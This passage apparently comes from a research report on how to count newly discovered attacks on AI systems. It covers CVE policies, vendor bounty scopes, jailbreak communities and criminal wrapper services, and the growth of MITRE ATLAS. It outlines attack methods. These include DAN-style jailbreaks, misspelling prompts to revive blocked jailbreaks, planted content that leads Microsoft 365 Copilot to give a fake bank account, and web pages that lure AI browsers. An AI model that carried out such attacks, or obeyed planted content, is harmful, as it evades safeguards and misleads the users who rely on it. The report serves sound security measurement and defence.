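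CNAs can also disagree about whether a flaw is a vulnerability. In January 2026 the CVE Board discussed a case in which a vendor did not at first regard a reported flaw as one. A second CNA disputed this on a researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. Board members noted that the 72-hour expectation for assigning an identifier starts only after someone has determined that the flaw is a vulnerability. If a vendor takes months to decide, the discovery may therefore be counted in the next year's total.

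### OpenAI's rule for its own products

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. Under the rule it set out on 20 November 2025, it generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software that it distributes, such as a program users install, but not to flaws on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). Jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and ways around its content policies are out of scope, and researchers report them through other channels.

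OpenAI also requires a flaw to be exploitable and important before it assigns a CVE identifier. It assigns none for misconfigurations, informational findings or fixes that only add an extra layer of defence. The policy covers flaws found outside the company's standard internal security processes, so an attack that its own testers discover may leave no record even if it affects installed software.

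By contrast, Microsoft in June 2024 and later Google announced CVE records for cloud flaws that require no customer action, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). This may explain why an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot has a record while similar attacks on ChatGPT do not. If two companies each fixed 20 such flaws in a year, CVE counts could show 20 vulnerabilities for one and none for the other. A company that switched to the more open policy would also suddenly appear less secure.

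OpenAI has since joined the trial, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that it and Anthropic received temporary CNA status for flaws their models find in certain software. The CVE Program tells participants that any public disclosure that meets its criteria should get an identifier, however minor the flaw. OpenAI could therefore file a record for a minor bug in someone else's software without filing one for a serious flaw on its own servers.

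A CNA with no CVE records may still have many flaws in the products it covers. In late 2024 the CVE Program contacted 124 CNAs that had been inactive for a year. Some said they had no vulnerabilities to disclose, but others had misunderstood their duties or were relying on outside services such as bug bounties.

### What 264 AI vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outside researchers. The University of Edinburgh team chose the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories compiled by the market research firm Gartner, and excluded companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, the team searched bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, which tell people how to report flaws in a site.

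The team found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%), not even a security email address. Another 21 offered only a contact, about 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and 40% ran a bounty programme. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks, though the share was 48% among companies that provide models. Among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

Two researchers independently coded 100 passages from the 48 policies and reached a kappa of 0.816, which indicates strong agreement. The policies contained 140 mentions of particular kinds of AI flaw, each listing the flaw as in or out of scope. The table shows eight of the 18 kinds.

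| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are uncertain. If one of the eight vendors that reject jailbreaks accepted them, the share in scope would rise from 27% to 36%. Treating the 11 mentions as a random sample of a larger group gives a 95% Wilson interval of 10% to 57%. For prompt injection, the interval is 45% to 88%. In places, Piao and colleagues also give figures of 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, which do not match their counts.

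Whether a vendor accepts a flaw seems to depend on how its policy describes it. Vendors accepted flaws defined by harm to the system, such as access to another customer's data, in 29 of 32 mentions (91%), but were less consistent about flaws defined by technique. A researcher who shows that planted text leaks a stranger's files is probably more likely to have the report accepted than one who reports "a jailbreak". Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

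The study sorts the vendors into three groups. The 46 proactive vendors address AI flaws and offer some way to report them, although eight of them offer only a separate channel without rewards. The 115 silent vendors have a reporting channel but do not mention AI. The 103 restrictive vendors either have no channel (96) or explicitly reject AI reports (7). The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that reject AI reports total 53, slightly more than the count of 48 policies that mention AI.

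Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. The code editor Cursor has such a policy, but the company has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, and it published an advisory about the flaw. The 18% is therefore a poor estimate of how many vendors would fix a flaw, because it counts only those that explain their position.

### How the policies changed

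For the 48 vendors whose policies mention AI, the Edinburgh team compared current policies with archived copies and bounty platforms' change logs. It found 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. Of these changes, 38% concerned what was in scope and 19% concerned what was excluded. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Seven companies made AI-related changes in 2023 and at least 20 did in 2024, when 13 added AI flaws to their scope. More than 15 made changes in the first eight months of 2025.

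Piao and colleagues report that Asana, a maker of project management software, accepted prompt injection in 2020, giving March in one place and June in another. That year looks doubtful because the attack on GPT-3 that researchers usually cite for prompt injection dates from September 2022. Asana may have meant something else by the phrase, or Piao and colleagues may have misdated the policy. The date matters because the study uses it to argue that vendors responded to prompt injection much faster than to model extraction.

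The evidence of a delay is stronger for model extraction. Researchers published the first such attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of it until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. A count based on vendor policies that named this attack would have started seven years late.

The team also compared the policies with 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database up to December 2024. About 320 of these involved vendors in the study. Of those, 26% concerned discrimination and toxic content, 25% system failures and limitations, and 15% misinformation. Two narrower categories, one for security flaws and attacks and the other for lack of capability or robustness, together made up 29%. The share involving an attacker was probably much lower, because a model can fail because it lacks capability, without anyone attacking it.

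Academic papers were closer to the policies. The team examined 359 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024, although the figure in the abstract is 260. A quarter of the papers were about model extraction or about inversion, which reconstructs training data.

The years 2023 and 2024 accounted for 45% of all incidents and 46% of the papers, but 70% of the AI mentions in policies. The comparison is rough because the three series begin in different years, but it suggests that opportunities to report AI flaws grew faster than incidents or research, so the number of accepted reports could rise steeply even if researchers found attacks at a constant rate.

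### What makes a bounty report valid

A bounty platform's yearly total of valid AI reports combines decisions made under many different policies. HackerOne and Bugcrowd host programmes for vendors, and both have added categories from a list of the ten main language model risks published by OWASP, a software security organisation. Researchers can therefore label a report "prompt injection" even if the vendor's policy does not mention AI. They could do this for 49 of the 115 vendors whose policies did not mention AI, but the label did not guarantee that the vendor would accept the report.

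The policies that Piao and colleagues collected would lead to different decisions on the same case, such as when a researcher gets a chatbot to produce forbidden text, but only in the researcher's own conversation.

| Vendor | Relevant rule | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seeks reports about the safety of its Claude models | Could be valid |
| Google | Rejects jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session | Not valid |
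| Priceline | Reviews AI reports individually and pays if someone could exploit the flaw in a meaningful way | Probably not valid |
| OpenAI | Sends model safety problems to a separate channel without a reward | Not valid as a bounty report |
| Tripadvisor | Excludes attacks on its AI systems | Not valid |

Among specialist programmes, Huntr concentrates on software for building and running AI, while Mozilla's 0DIN pays for flaws in generative models themselves. Adding their totals to HackerOne's would mix AI infrastructure flaws, jailbreaks and ordinary product bugs.

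Anyone using a platform's figure should check whether it covers reports received, reports accepted or rewards paid. Participants at the CVE Program's July 2026 forum described a rise in duplicates, false positives and reports with details made up by AI. Companies also received reports of flaws their own staff had found months earlier. A total of submissions would include all of these. A total of accepted reports should leave out false positives, but it still counts findings rather than techniques.

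### How a new bounty raises the count

Earlier research cited by Piao and colleagues found that bounty programmes increase the number of reported flaws. One reason is that rewards attract people who would otherwise have tested something else. Of 33 programmes whose rewards for AI flaws were public, nine paid more for these flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, four paid less, and 20 used the same scale. A vendor that raises its rewards for AI flaws may receive more reports even if its product has not become less secure.

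A new bounty can also prompt reports of old discoveries. Suppose researchers already know 40 unreported ways to attack an assistant and discover ten more each year. The vendor opens a bounty in January 2026, and the researchers report everything they know. The number of reported attacks goes from zero in 2025 to 50 in 2026 and then falls to ten in 2027, although researchers made ten discoveries in each of those years.

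Growth in the number of programmes has a similar effect. In another hypothetical example, 100 programmes accept reports of AI flaws in the first year and receive five valid ones each, for a total of 500. The next year, 300 programmes receive four each, for a total of 1,200. The platform could announce a 140% increase even though reports per programme fell by 20%.

The simplest check is to count reports only from programmes that were open in both years and accepted the same kinds of flaw. In this example, if the original 100 programmes also averaged four reports each in the second year, their total would have fallen from 500 to 400. Archived policies can show which programmes changed their scope, except at the ten vendors in the Edinburgh study whose private programmes showed their rules only to invited researchers. Changes in rewards and in the number of people searching would still affect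 the comparison.

### Collecting the cases

Totals from bounty platforms cannot be added directly to a count of new techniques because they do not describe the individual attacks, and coders need documents that do.

| Source | What to collect | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor advisories | Security pages, release notes and GitHub advisories | Vendors choose what to announce |
| Researchers' posts | The steps, the product, test dates and any reply from the vendor | Several posts may describe one attack |
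| Public bounty reports | The full report and the vendor's decision | Many reports stay private |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | The entry and the documents it links to | Entries may describe failures without an attacker |

A good starting point is a fixed list of vendors, searched the same way every year. The list should include vendors with no reporting channel, because researchers may still publish attacks on their products. Coders should also save a dated copy of each vendor's policy so they can check whether a jump in advisories reflects a change in the policy's scope.

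AVID can help find cases that have no CVE. According to Keller, it is building a taxonomy of AI failures at different stages of development. A model that gives worse answers to some groups of people could count as a failure even if nobody attacked it, so coders should apply the codebook to every entry. AVID is easy to confuse with AIVD, the database that Fazelnia and colleagues proposed in 2024.

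An attack on a hosted product may not be repeatable a week later, because the vendor can change the model at any time and the same prompt can produce different outputs. Coders should therefore look for the test date, the number of attempts and the number that worked. A vendor's acknowledgement is useful evidence, but requiring one would exclude attacks that vendors ignored. Piao and colleagues describe a research team that told several companies their language software could be attacked with invisible text characters. The team got little response, and most model providers did not fix the problem at the time.

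For each case, coders should note one or more reasons why there seems to be no CVE: model behaviour, a hosted product, a vendor's exclusion, no reporting channel or an unclear reason. If the share of cases involving hosted products rises, for example, the CVE list is probably missing more attacks than before.

Coders should also search for CVEs again before publishing the total, because some records arrive late. In November 2025 the CVE Board heard about an experimental process for public flaws that had no identifier because several CNAs were each leaving it to another to assign one. The process had already resolved more than ten cases. If a late record matches a listed attack, coders should add the identifier to the existing entry and keep the original publication date.

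Coders would apply the same codebook to the seven ChatGPT issues as to other findings. If three of the issues used the same technique and another matched an attack from an earlier year, the seven would add at most four new techniques.

Coders cannot examine an attack that neither the researcher nor the vendor publishes, even if the vendor paid for the report. OpenAI, for example, asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential until it has a fix or sufficient mitigation, and then works with them on when to disclose it.

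## Counting attacks on underground forums

Some attacks that researchers and vendors never publish still circulate among the people who use them. Criminals discuss and sell methods on forums, online markets, and Telegram and Discord channels. Hobbyists swap jailbreaks more openly, on Reddit and prompt-sharing websites. However, most posts in these places that mention AI have nothing to do with attacking an AI system.

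### Who can read the posts

Many criminal forums are on the ordinary web, but visitors can reach others only through anonymity networks such as Tor, which hide where a user is connecting from. Researchers collect posts with scrapers, programs that open each page and copy its text. For *Malla*, a study of criminal language model services, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) scraped nine markets and forums. When a site blocked their scraper with a puzzle meant to keep out bots, they solved it by hand.

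Academics can avoid much of this work by using CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts kept by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, if their institution signs a licence agreement with the University of Cambridge. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used CrimeBB to study how criminals are adopting AI in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. To protect the people who wrote the posts, they don't name the forums and reword every quotation, so readers can't check a quoted post by searching for it. Security companies have their own collections but generally publish only their conclusions.

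Public jailbreak communities are easier to study. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected prompts from three Reddit groups, six Discord servers, three websites and two published datasets. The Discord servers required an invitation, but the team found them through a public directory.

### Mentions, tools, accounts and methods

Reports on underground AI activity often add together four things, and only one of them belongs in a count of new attacks.

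| What the post contains | Example | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of AI | A discussion of whether AI will take programmers' jobs | No |
| A tool for sale | A subscription to a chatbot advertised as unrestricted | Only if the tool uses a new attack method |
| A stolen or resold account | Cheap access to a premium chatbot | No |
| A method of attacking an AI system | Steps that make a named chatbot ignore its restrictions | Yes, if it passes the codebook's tests |

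Hughes and colleagues found that threads about AI and employment increased sharply in 2025. Some forum members also use chatbots to write filler posts to build their reputation, which annoys other members and adds to the number of posts about AI.

Criminals' use of AI against other targets is also separate from attacks on AI systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a serious case in which criminals very probably used an AI model to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a system administration tool, which was not itself an AI system.

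The same Google report lists 11 tools that criminals can use to get around usage limits and access language models on a large scale. Some register accounts automatically, and others pool many accounts so that no single one reaches its limit. The codebook excludes these tools because they aren't AI-specific attacks.

Most of the remaining methods are jailbreaks, which go into the separate "J" subtotal, so forum data will have little effect on the main total.

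### Searching and classifying

Researchers first choose the forums and then search them for relevant posts. Hughes and colleagues used 13 search terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". The last two have many meanings unrelated to AI, and the search returned a whole thread if any post in it matched. It found 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 had started since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

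A language model then sorted these threads and labelled 2,603 as being about "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it) or about hacking in the same way. The researchers read the threads and found that roughly 80% of those labels were right, which leaves about 2,080 relevant threads. The finer labels, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, were wrong almost every time. None of the labels covered attacks on AI systems, and nearly all of the 2,603 threads were about something else.

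The team also used software that groups threads by topic without a preset list of topics. It produced 122 topics, 11 of them about AI, and threads in those 11 never exceeded 100 a month up to December 2025. This is probably an undercount, because the software failed to assign 43.7% of threads to any topic on six discussion boards devoted to AI. If it missed the same share of AI threads everywhere, the monthly peak would still be below about 180.

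The main studies collected different things, and their totals shrank a great deal along the way.

| Study | Period | Starting material | Kept | After grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | December 2022 to December 2023 | 15,140 prompts | 1,405 jailbreaks | 131 groups |
| Lin and colleagues | November 2022 to October 2023 | 13,353 market and forum listings | 25 listings for criminal AI services | 14 services |
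| Gasmi and colleagues | January to May 2025 | 352 possible attack prompts | 312 readable files | 198 prompts |
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to December 2025 | 97,895 threads | 2,603 labelled threads | Not grouped |

The third study, *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025), describes a system that monitors Reddit, Discord, GitHub, Twitter and security forums. Discord supplied 43% of its prompts and the security forums only 8%.

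Shen and colleagues identified jailbreaks mainly by users' own tags. To check the tags, three people independently labelled 200 tagged prompts and 200 ordinary ones. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.925, so people can recognise a jailbreak prompt fairly reliably, but it is harder to decide whether the jailbreak is new.

### Grouping near-identical prompts

People copy jailbreaks, change a few words and post them again. Counting every version would mostly measure how popular a jailbreak is.

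Shen and colleagues compared prompts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A common way to convert the distance into a similarity score is:

similarity = 1 − (changes needed ÷ length of the longer text)

Two 2,000-character prompts that differ by 600 changes have a similarity of 0.7. The team linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5, which was about 4,500 of the 986,310 pairs (0.457%). The Louvain algorithm then found 131 groups with many links inside them and few to other groups. Three other algorithms found 127, 130 and 140 groups, so the choice of algorithm made only a modest difference, though a different similarity threshold could matter more.

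The method compares prompts by spelling, so the 131 groups do not correspond to 131 techniques. One early jailbreak asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who had no rules. "DAN" is among the top keywords of four of the 11 largest groups, so coders who compare mechanisms might merge several of them. The method could also put a translated prompt in a different group from the original, although the codebook counts both as the same technique.

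Gasmi and colleagues instead compared prompts by meaning. Their software turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treated two prompts as duplicates if the similarity between their lists was at least 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. This should catch more paraphrases, but it could also merge two different methods whose prompts use similar stories.

Scaling up *PrompTrend*'s 198 prompts from five months to 475 a year would be a mistake, because the prompts were unique only in comparison with each other. Some may have been years old, and the GitHub pages that the system searched included security research, which a count of papers would already cover. *PrompTrend* also reports 2,800 unique vulnerabilities, without reconciling that figure with the 198.

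Software can still group near-copies. Coders can then read a few prompts from each group and compare their mechanisms, as the codebook requires.

### Dating the first appearance

The date of a group is the date of its earliest known post. For the original DAN prompt and its close variants, Shen and colleagues found a first post on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants in other communities about a month later. The jailbreak may have started earlier, since an earlier post could have been deleted or be on a site that nobody searched.

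Jailbreaks usually appeared on websites last, on average 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord, so a count based only on websites would place some December jailbreaks in the following year.

Closed channels cause longer delays. A group of prompts the team named "Anarchy" appeared on Discord on 3 April 2023 but reached the websites only after 109 days and Reddit after 142. Some users had asked others not to share the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

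The codebook uses the date a document became public, so coders need to decide whether an invitation-only server is public. A reasonable rule is to treat it as public if anyone who asks can join, and as closed if a moderator vets new members. If a document appeared earlier in a closed channel, coders can record that date separately.

Some collections can't be used to date attacks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that two of its datasets of chatbot conversations had no dates and that several others were concentrated in short periods.

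### Testing whether a prompt works

A post that claims to break a chatbot may be wrong, so coders should look for evidence or, where the law and the vendor's rules allow it, test the prompt. Test results depend heavily on when coders run the test. Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups on three versions of the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success rate | Success rate of the best prompt |
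|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |

A coder testing these prompts would have accepted most of them in June but rejected most at the end of the year. However, when the researchers misspelled 10% of the words in the old prompts, the best success rate on the November version rose to 85.7%. Under the codebook, the misspelled prompts count as the same technique.

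Newer jailbreaks seem to stop working much faster than older ones. Hughes and colleagues report that since late 2024, forum users have had more trouble finding jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots, and that the ones they find usually work for only a few days or a week. An annual test would miss nearly all of these. Coders should therefore test each prompt soon after it first appears, on the version that customers are using, and keep it in the count even if the vendor later fixes the problem.

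Users' votes can sometimes replace a test of whether a prompt works. JailbreakChat, a website that operated from early 2023 to 2024, let users vote for prompts that worked and against those that didn't. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats the net vote as a signal of a prompt's success over time, because users could change their votes. But few people are likely to return and change their vote after a vendor stops a prompt from working, so a popular prompt could stay near the top of the list.

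Coders also need to decide how often a prompt must work to count as a jailbreak. Gasmi and colleagues tried 198 prompts in 71 altered forms on nine commercial models, or 639 combinations per prompt, and 2.0% of attempts succeeded. The number of working jailbreaks could be about 4, if a few prompts worked every time, or 198, if every prompt worked about 13 times. Because the prompts had been altered, a success also doesn't prove that the original post worked.

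### One method sold as many products

In November 2025, Girnus and colleagues investigated a criminal language model and found that it was a wrapper, a program that passed customers' requests to several mainstream AI services with a jailbreak added. Its seller had claimed to host the model independently. They report that such repackaged access has become standard in underground markets and that independently developed criminal models are rare.

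Suppose a seller offers one jailbreak under five brand names and advertises each brand on three markets. Counting listings would give 15 attacks and counting brands would give five, but there is only one technique. If the jailbreak was already public, there are no new attacks.

The services that Lin and colleagues studied in 2023 followed this pattern. The team found 25 listings for 14 services from 11 sellers, one of whom posted 11 of the listings. The team recovered jailbreak prompts from only three services and part of a prompt from a fourth, EscapeGPT. The partial prompt closely resembled one already available on JailbreakChat.

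Two other services, WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, sent requests without a jailbreak to older OpenAI models, which would produce malicious code anyway. Selling access to a model with weak restrictions may help criminals, but it doesn't require an attack on the model.

The developers of one well-known criminal chatbot eventually admitted in a 2024 forum post that their product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and they complained about the media attention. The quoted wording comes from Hughes and colleagues, who reworded the post.

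Listings are also a poor guide to how many services are running. By March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings that Lin and colleagues had found were still up, but only four of the nine services they had obtained still worked. Three others had closed because OpenAI retired the models they depended on.

### What the growth percentages measure

Lin and colleagues report that listings for criminal AI services rose from two to 12 in July and August 2023. Many of the listings advertised products built on similar models, and the count doesn't measure how many new jailbreaks appeared.

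The number of search results can rise just as steeply. Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which raised the number of threads since November 2022 that matched their search terms from 97,895 to 175,290. If the two samples are comparable, the average rose from about 2,600 matching threads a month before 10 December 2025 to about 11,000 afterwards, an increase of more than 300%. The team doesn't present this as a growth rate, and the reason for the increase is unclear. Criminals may have talked more about AI as they began to use it for everyday work, or the later collection may have covered more forums.

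A company that publishes a percentage change should say whether it counted posts, threads, listings, accounts or methods, and whether it searched the same forums in both years. Even with a fixed list of forums, the count can be skewed when users move to other sites. In the jailbreak data from 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied most of the prompts until August, but websites supplied more than 75% from September. A researcher who followed only Reddit and Discord would have seen a fall partly because users had moved to websites. Researchers can use the fixed list to calculate growth and add new sites to a separate, fuller total.

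### Deleted posts, scams and boasting

Deleted posts can also make posting appear to grow when it hasn't. Suppose users publish 100 jailbreak posts every month and delete 5% of the surviving posts each month. A researcher who scrapes the forum once, at the end of December, would find all 100 posts from December but only about 57 from January, so posting would seem to have risen by 76% during the year. Frequent scraping avoids most of this problem. Gasmi and colleagues, for example, checked their sources every hour.

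Scams inflate counts of tools. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them. Other buyers of WormGPT and FraudGPT also reported being cheated. WormGPT's two known cryptocurrency addresses still took in about $28,000 in under two months. Sales figures therefore show demand for a tool but don't prove that it exists.

It is less clear how many working attacks stay hidden. Hughes and colleagues argue that anyone with a reliable method would gain status and customers by showing it off, so the lack of success stories suggests that few exist. This is plausible for people selling tools, but someone with a working jailbreak also has a good reason to keep quiet, because vendors can fix the jailbreaks they see. The Discord users who asked others not to share their prompts clearly understood this. Forum counts may therefore include many false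 claims and miss some of the best methods.

Most new attacks probably don't begin on criminal forums. Hughes and colleagues say that new kinds of vulnerability rarely come from the criminal underground, which lacks the money and skills for research and mostly adapts other people's work. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that in early 2026 attackers had made no breakthrough against the core security of leading models. Google has an interest in saying this because it makes one of those models, but it also sells threat intelligence and would gain from a more alarming finding.

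Other companies that sell monitoring of criminal forums have the same incentive to describe a growing threat. Hughes and colleagues sell no such product, but they are openly sceptical of the hype around AI. The forums they studied also leave out government hackers and organised crime groups.

Coders will probably find more new jailbreaks in public communities than in criminal markets. According to Gasmi and colleagues, users often share techniques there weeks or months before formal security assessments cover them. Most contributors are amateurs. In the data from Shen and colleagues, 79% of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, while 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Coders could find new methods early with little effort by following those 28 accounts, as long as they also sample the rest. Some of the less popular prompts worked just as well, and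 three of them still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

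## Counting attacks in curated catalogues and incident records

A curated catalogue can save coders much of the sorting that papers, records and forum posts require, because its editors have already decided what belongs in it. But the total then depends on the editors' rules and how fast they work. The best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems is MITRE ATLAS. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, MITRE began building it with Microsoft and other contributors in 2020 under a different name, and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021.

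### How MITRE ATLAS accepts an entry

An ATLAS technique is one thing an attacker does, such as poisoning training data. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A case study describes a whole attack as a sequence of techniques. ATLAS also groups techniques into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data.

Anyone can propose a technique or a case study, and MITRE decides whether to add it. Contributors of case studies break the attack into steps and match each step to a technique. A step that fits no existing technique can become a new technique. Every technique needs support from published research or a documented incident, according to CyberDefenders.

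In September 2025 MITRE began grading the evidence behind each technique. Its *Updates* (2025) defines three levels, which only roughly match the codebook's test of whether an attack worked on a deployed system.

| Level | Evidence that MITRE requires | Does it pass the "deployed" test? |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting | Usually not |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red team exercise (an authorised test attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system | Only if the system was a product in real use, or the same released version |
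| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system | Normally yes |

A system can be "realistic" without being deployed, as when a testing team builds an office assistant that no office has used. Coders should therefore check the original demonstration before they accept a technique from the middle level.

A technique can also move up a level without anyone discovering a new attack. If ATLAS lists ten feasible techniques and criminals start using four of them next year, the number of realized techniques rises by four. That rise would matter to anyone defending a system, but it doesn't belong in a count of discoveries.

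CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, but some had no hostile attacker. In one, Microsoft's own red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused. This attack meets the codebook's test because the model was in use, but it isn't evidence of crime.

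Trend Micro contributed a case study in which an attacker poisons an AI model stored in a container registry, an online store of packaged software. The company found more than 8,000 exposed registries, 70% of which let outsiders add or replace files. In its announcement, Trend Micro calls the case a "real-world data poisoning attack" but also says that such a compromise "could" poison a model. The exposed registries show that such an attack is possible, but coders would need the full case study to tell whether anyone carried it out.

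### The size of ATLAS by release

MITRE's release notes give the catalogue's totals at its launch in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021), in October 2021 (MITRE) and in September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* takes the November 2025 figures from MITRE's changelog. MITRE (2026) gives the number of techniques for May 2026, and CyberDefenders gives the other two figures for that month.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
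|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 101 | About 69 | 57 |

ATLAS gained 36 techniques in the 51 months from its launch to September 2025, and another 35 in the next eight months. If each technique were a newly discovered attack, the rate of discovery would have risen about sixfold.

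Comparing a count of techniques alone with one that includes sub-techniques can create a false jump. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, writes that ATLAS has 170 techniques. That matches the May 2026 total with sub-techniques included. Comparing it with the September 2025 count of 66, which excludes sub-techniques, would give growth of 158%. Counted consistently, growth was 53% for techniques alone and 52% with sub-techniques.

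The totals also leave out removed entries. ATLAS had 16 tactics at launch, 15 in September 2025 and 16 again that November, so MITRE must have removed or merged at least one. MITRE also renames entries. "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025, and a program that compared the lists from before and after the change by name would count it as a new technique.

Many techniques in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue are steps that attackers also use against ordinary computers. MITRE imported several from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on corporate networks, and the May 2026 list still includes "Valid Accounts", "Active Scanning" and "Acquire Infrastructure". The last of these covers renting a server before attacking a chatbot, which isn't itself an attack on AI.

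MITRE's data file for the July 2026 release of ATLAS gives each entry a creation date, but these dates aren't reliable enough to build a yearly series. The tactic "Persistence", meaning keeping access to a system, has a creation date of 24 January 2022. ATLAS took 14 tactics from ATT&CK at its launch in June 2021, and ATT&CK had only 14, so Persistence must have been among them.

Even a correct creation date would show when MITRE catalogued an attack, which may be years after someone discovered it. For example, one ATLAS case study covers Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users fed it abuse in 2016, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. ATLAS opened under its present name five years later.

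### Where the new entries came from

Much of the recent growth came from a few organised efforts. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, keeps an open-source list of attack techniques, and MITRE has adopted entries from it in batches.

The first batch, in March 2025, was based on a single demonstrated attack. An outsider places false content where Microsoft 365 Copilot will find it. When an employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, it gives the outsider's account number and cites a genuine-looking file, and the employee pays the wrong account. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* reports that the collaboration added one case study, eight techniques and four sub-techniques.

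The new entries describe parts of the same attack, including finding out which documents Copilot searches, learning the special characters that separate documents from instructions, writing text that a particular question will retrieve, hiding that text from human readers and faking the citation. Listing these steps separately helps defenders, who can try to block any one of them. Under the codebook, however, the whole attack counts as at most one new technique, in which the attacker controls content that the system reads, the model treats it as genuine, and the answer misdirects a payment.

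Zenity lists another 14 techniques and sub-techniques in its second batch, all about AI agents. They account for all but one of the 15 additions in MITRE's notes for September 2025. Several cover different information that an attacker might find in the same place. For example, ATLAS has separate sub-techniques for reading an agent's configuration to learn which data it can access, which tools it has and which events trigger it.

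The third batch, in early 2026, had five techniques. Zenity describes one called AI Agent Clickbait, in which a web page lures an AI browser into clicking a link or copying malicious code. It could well count as new under the codebook if nobody had described it earlier. Another, AI Service API, came from the SesameOp case, in which attackers sent commands to their malware through OpenAI's Assistants API to make the traffic look legitimate. The codebook would exclude SesameOp because the attackers used the AI service to relay messages without making it misbehave.

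MITRE's own Secure AI project, which began in 2024, contributed more than Zenity. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit it with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. If all of those were still in the catalogue in May 2026, the project supplied at least a quarter of the 170 techniques and sub-techniques and a third of the case studies. Zenity's three batches come to 31 entries, or 18% of the techniques and sub-techniques. The two shares can't be added because the project's total may include some of Zenity's entries.

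The project also made it easier to submit entries to MITRE ATLAS and moved it to monthly releases. Like a shorter publication delay, both changes could raise the number of entries in a given year even if researchers kept publishing attacks at the same rate.

The project also introduced rapid investigations of new incidents. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes one that mapped incidents involving the AI agent OpenClaw to ATLAS. Studying a popular product closely is a sensible way to find gaps in a catalogue, but MITRE might have added different techniques if it had picked a different agent that month, even though the OpenClaw attacks would still have happened.

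Contributors also have commercial reasons to take part. Trend Micro stressed in its announcement that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020, which makes its own contribution look exclusive. A year later, ATLAS had 57 case studies. When a security company sees a competitor gain publicity from a case study, it has a good reason to submit its own.

Coders can still use ATLAS to build the list of known techniques that a project needs before its first counted year, and the research cited in each entry can lead them to attacks that a search of papers missed. They should date and classify each attack from the original document, and should not increase the total just because MITRE published a new entry.

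### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, whether or not there was an attacker. Members of the public submit reports, and editors group reports about the same event into one incident. This is why Apruzzese and colleagues could search more than 1,600 reports in 2022, while the Edinburgh team counted only 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024.

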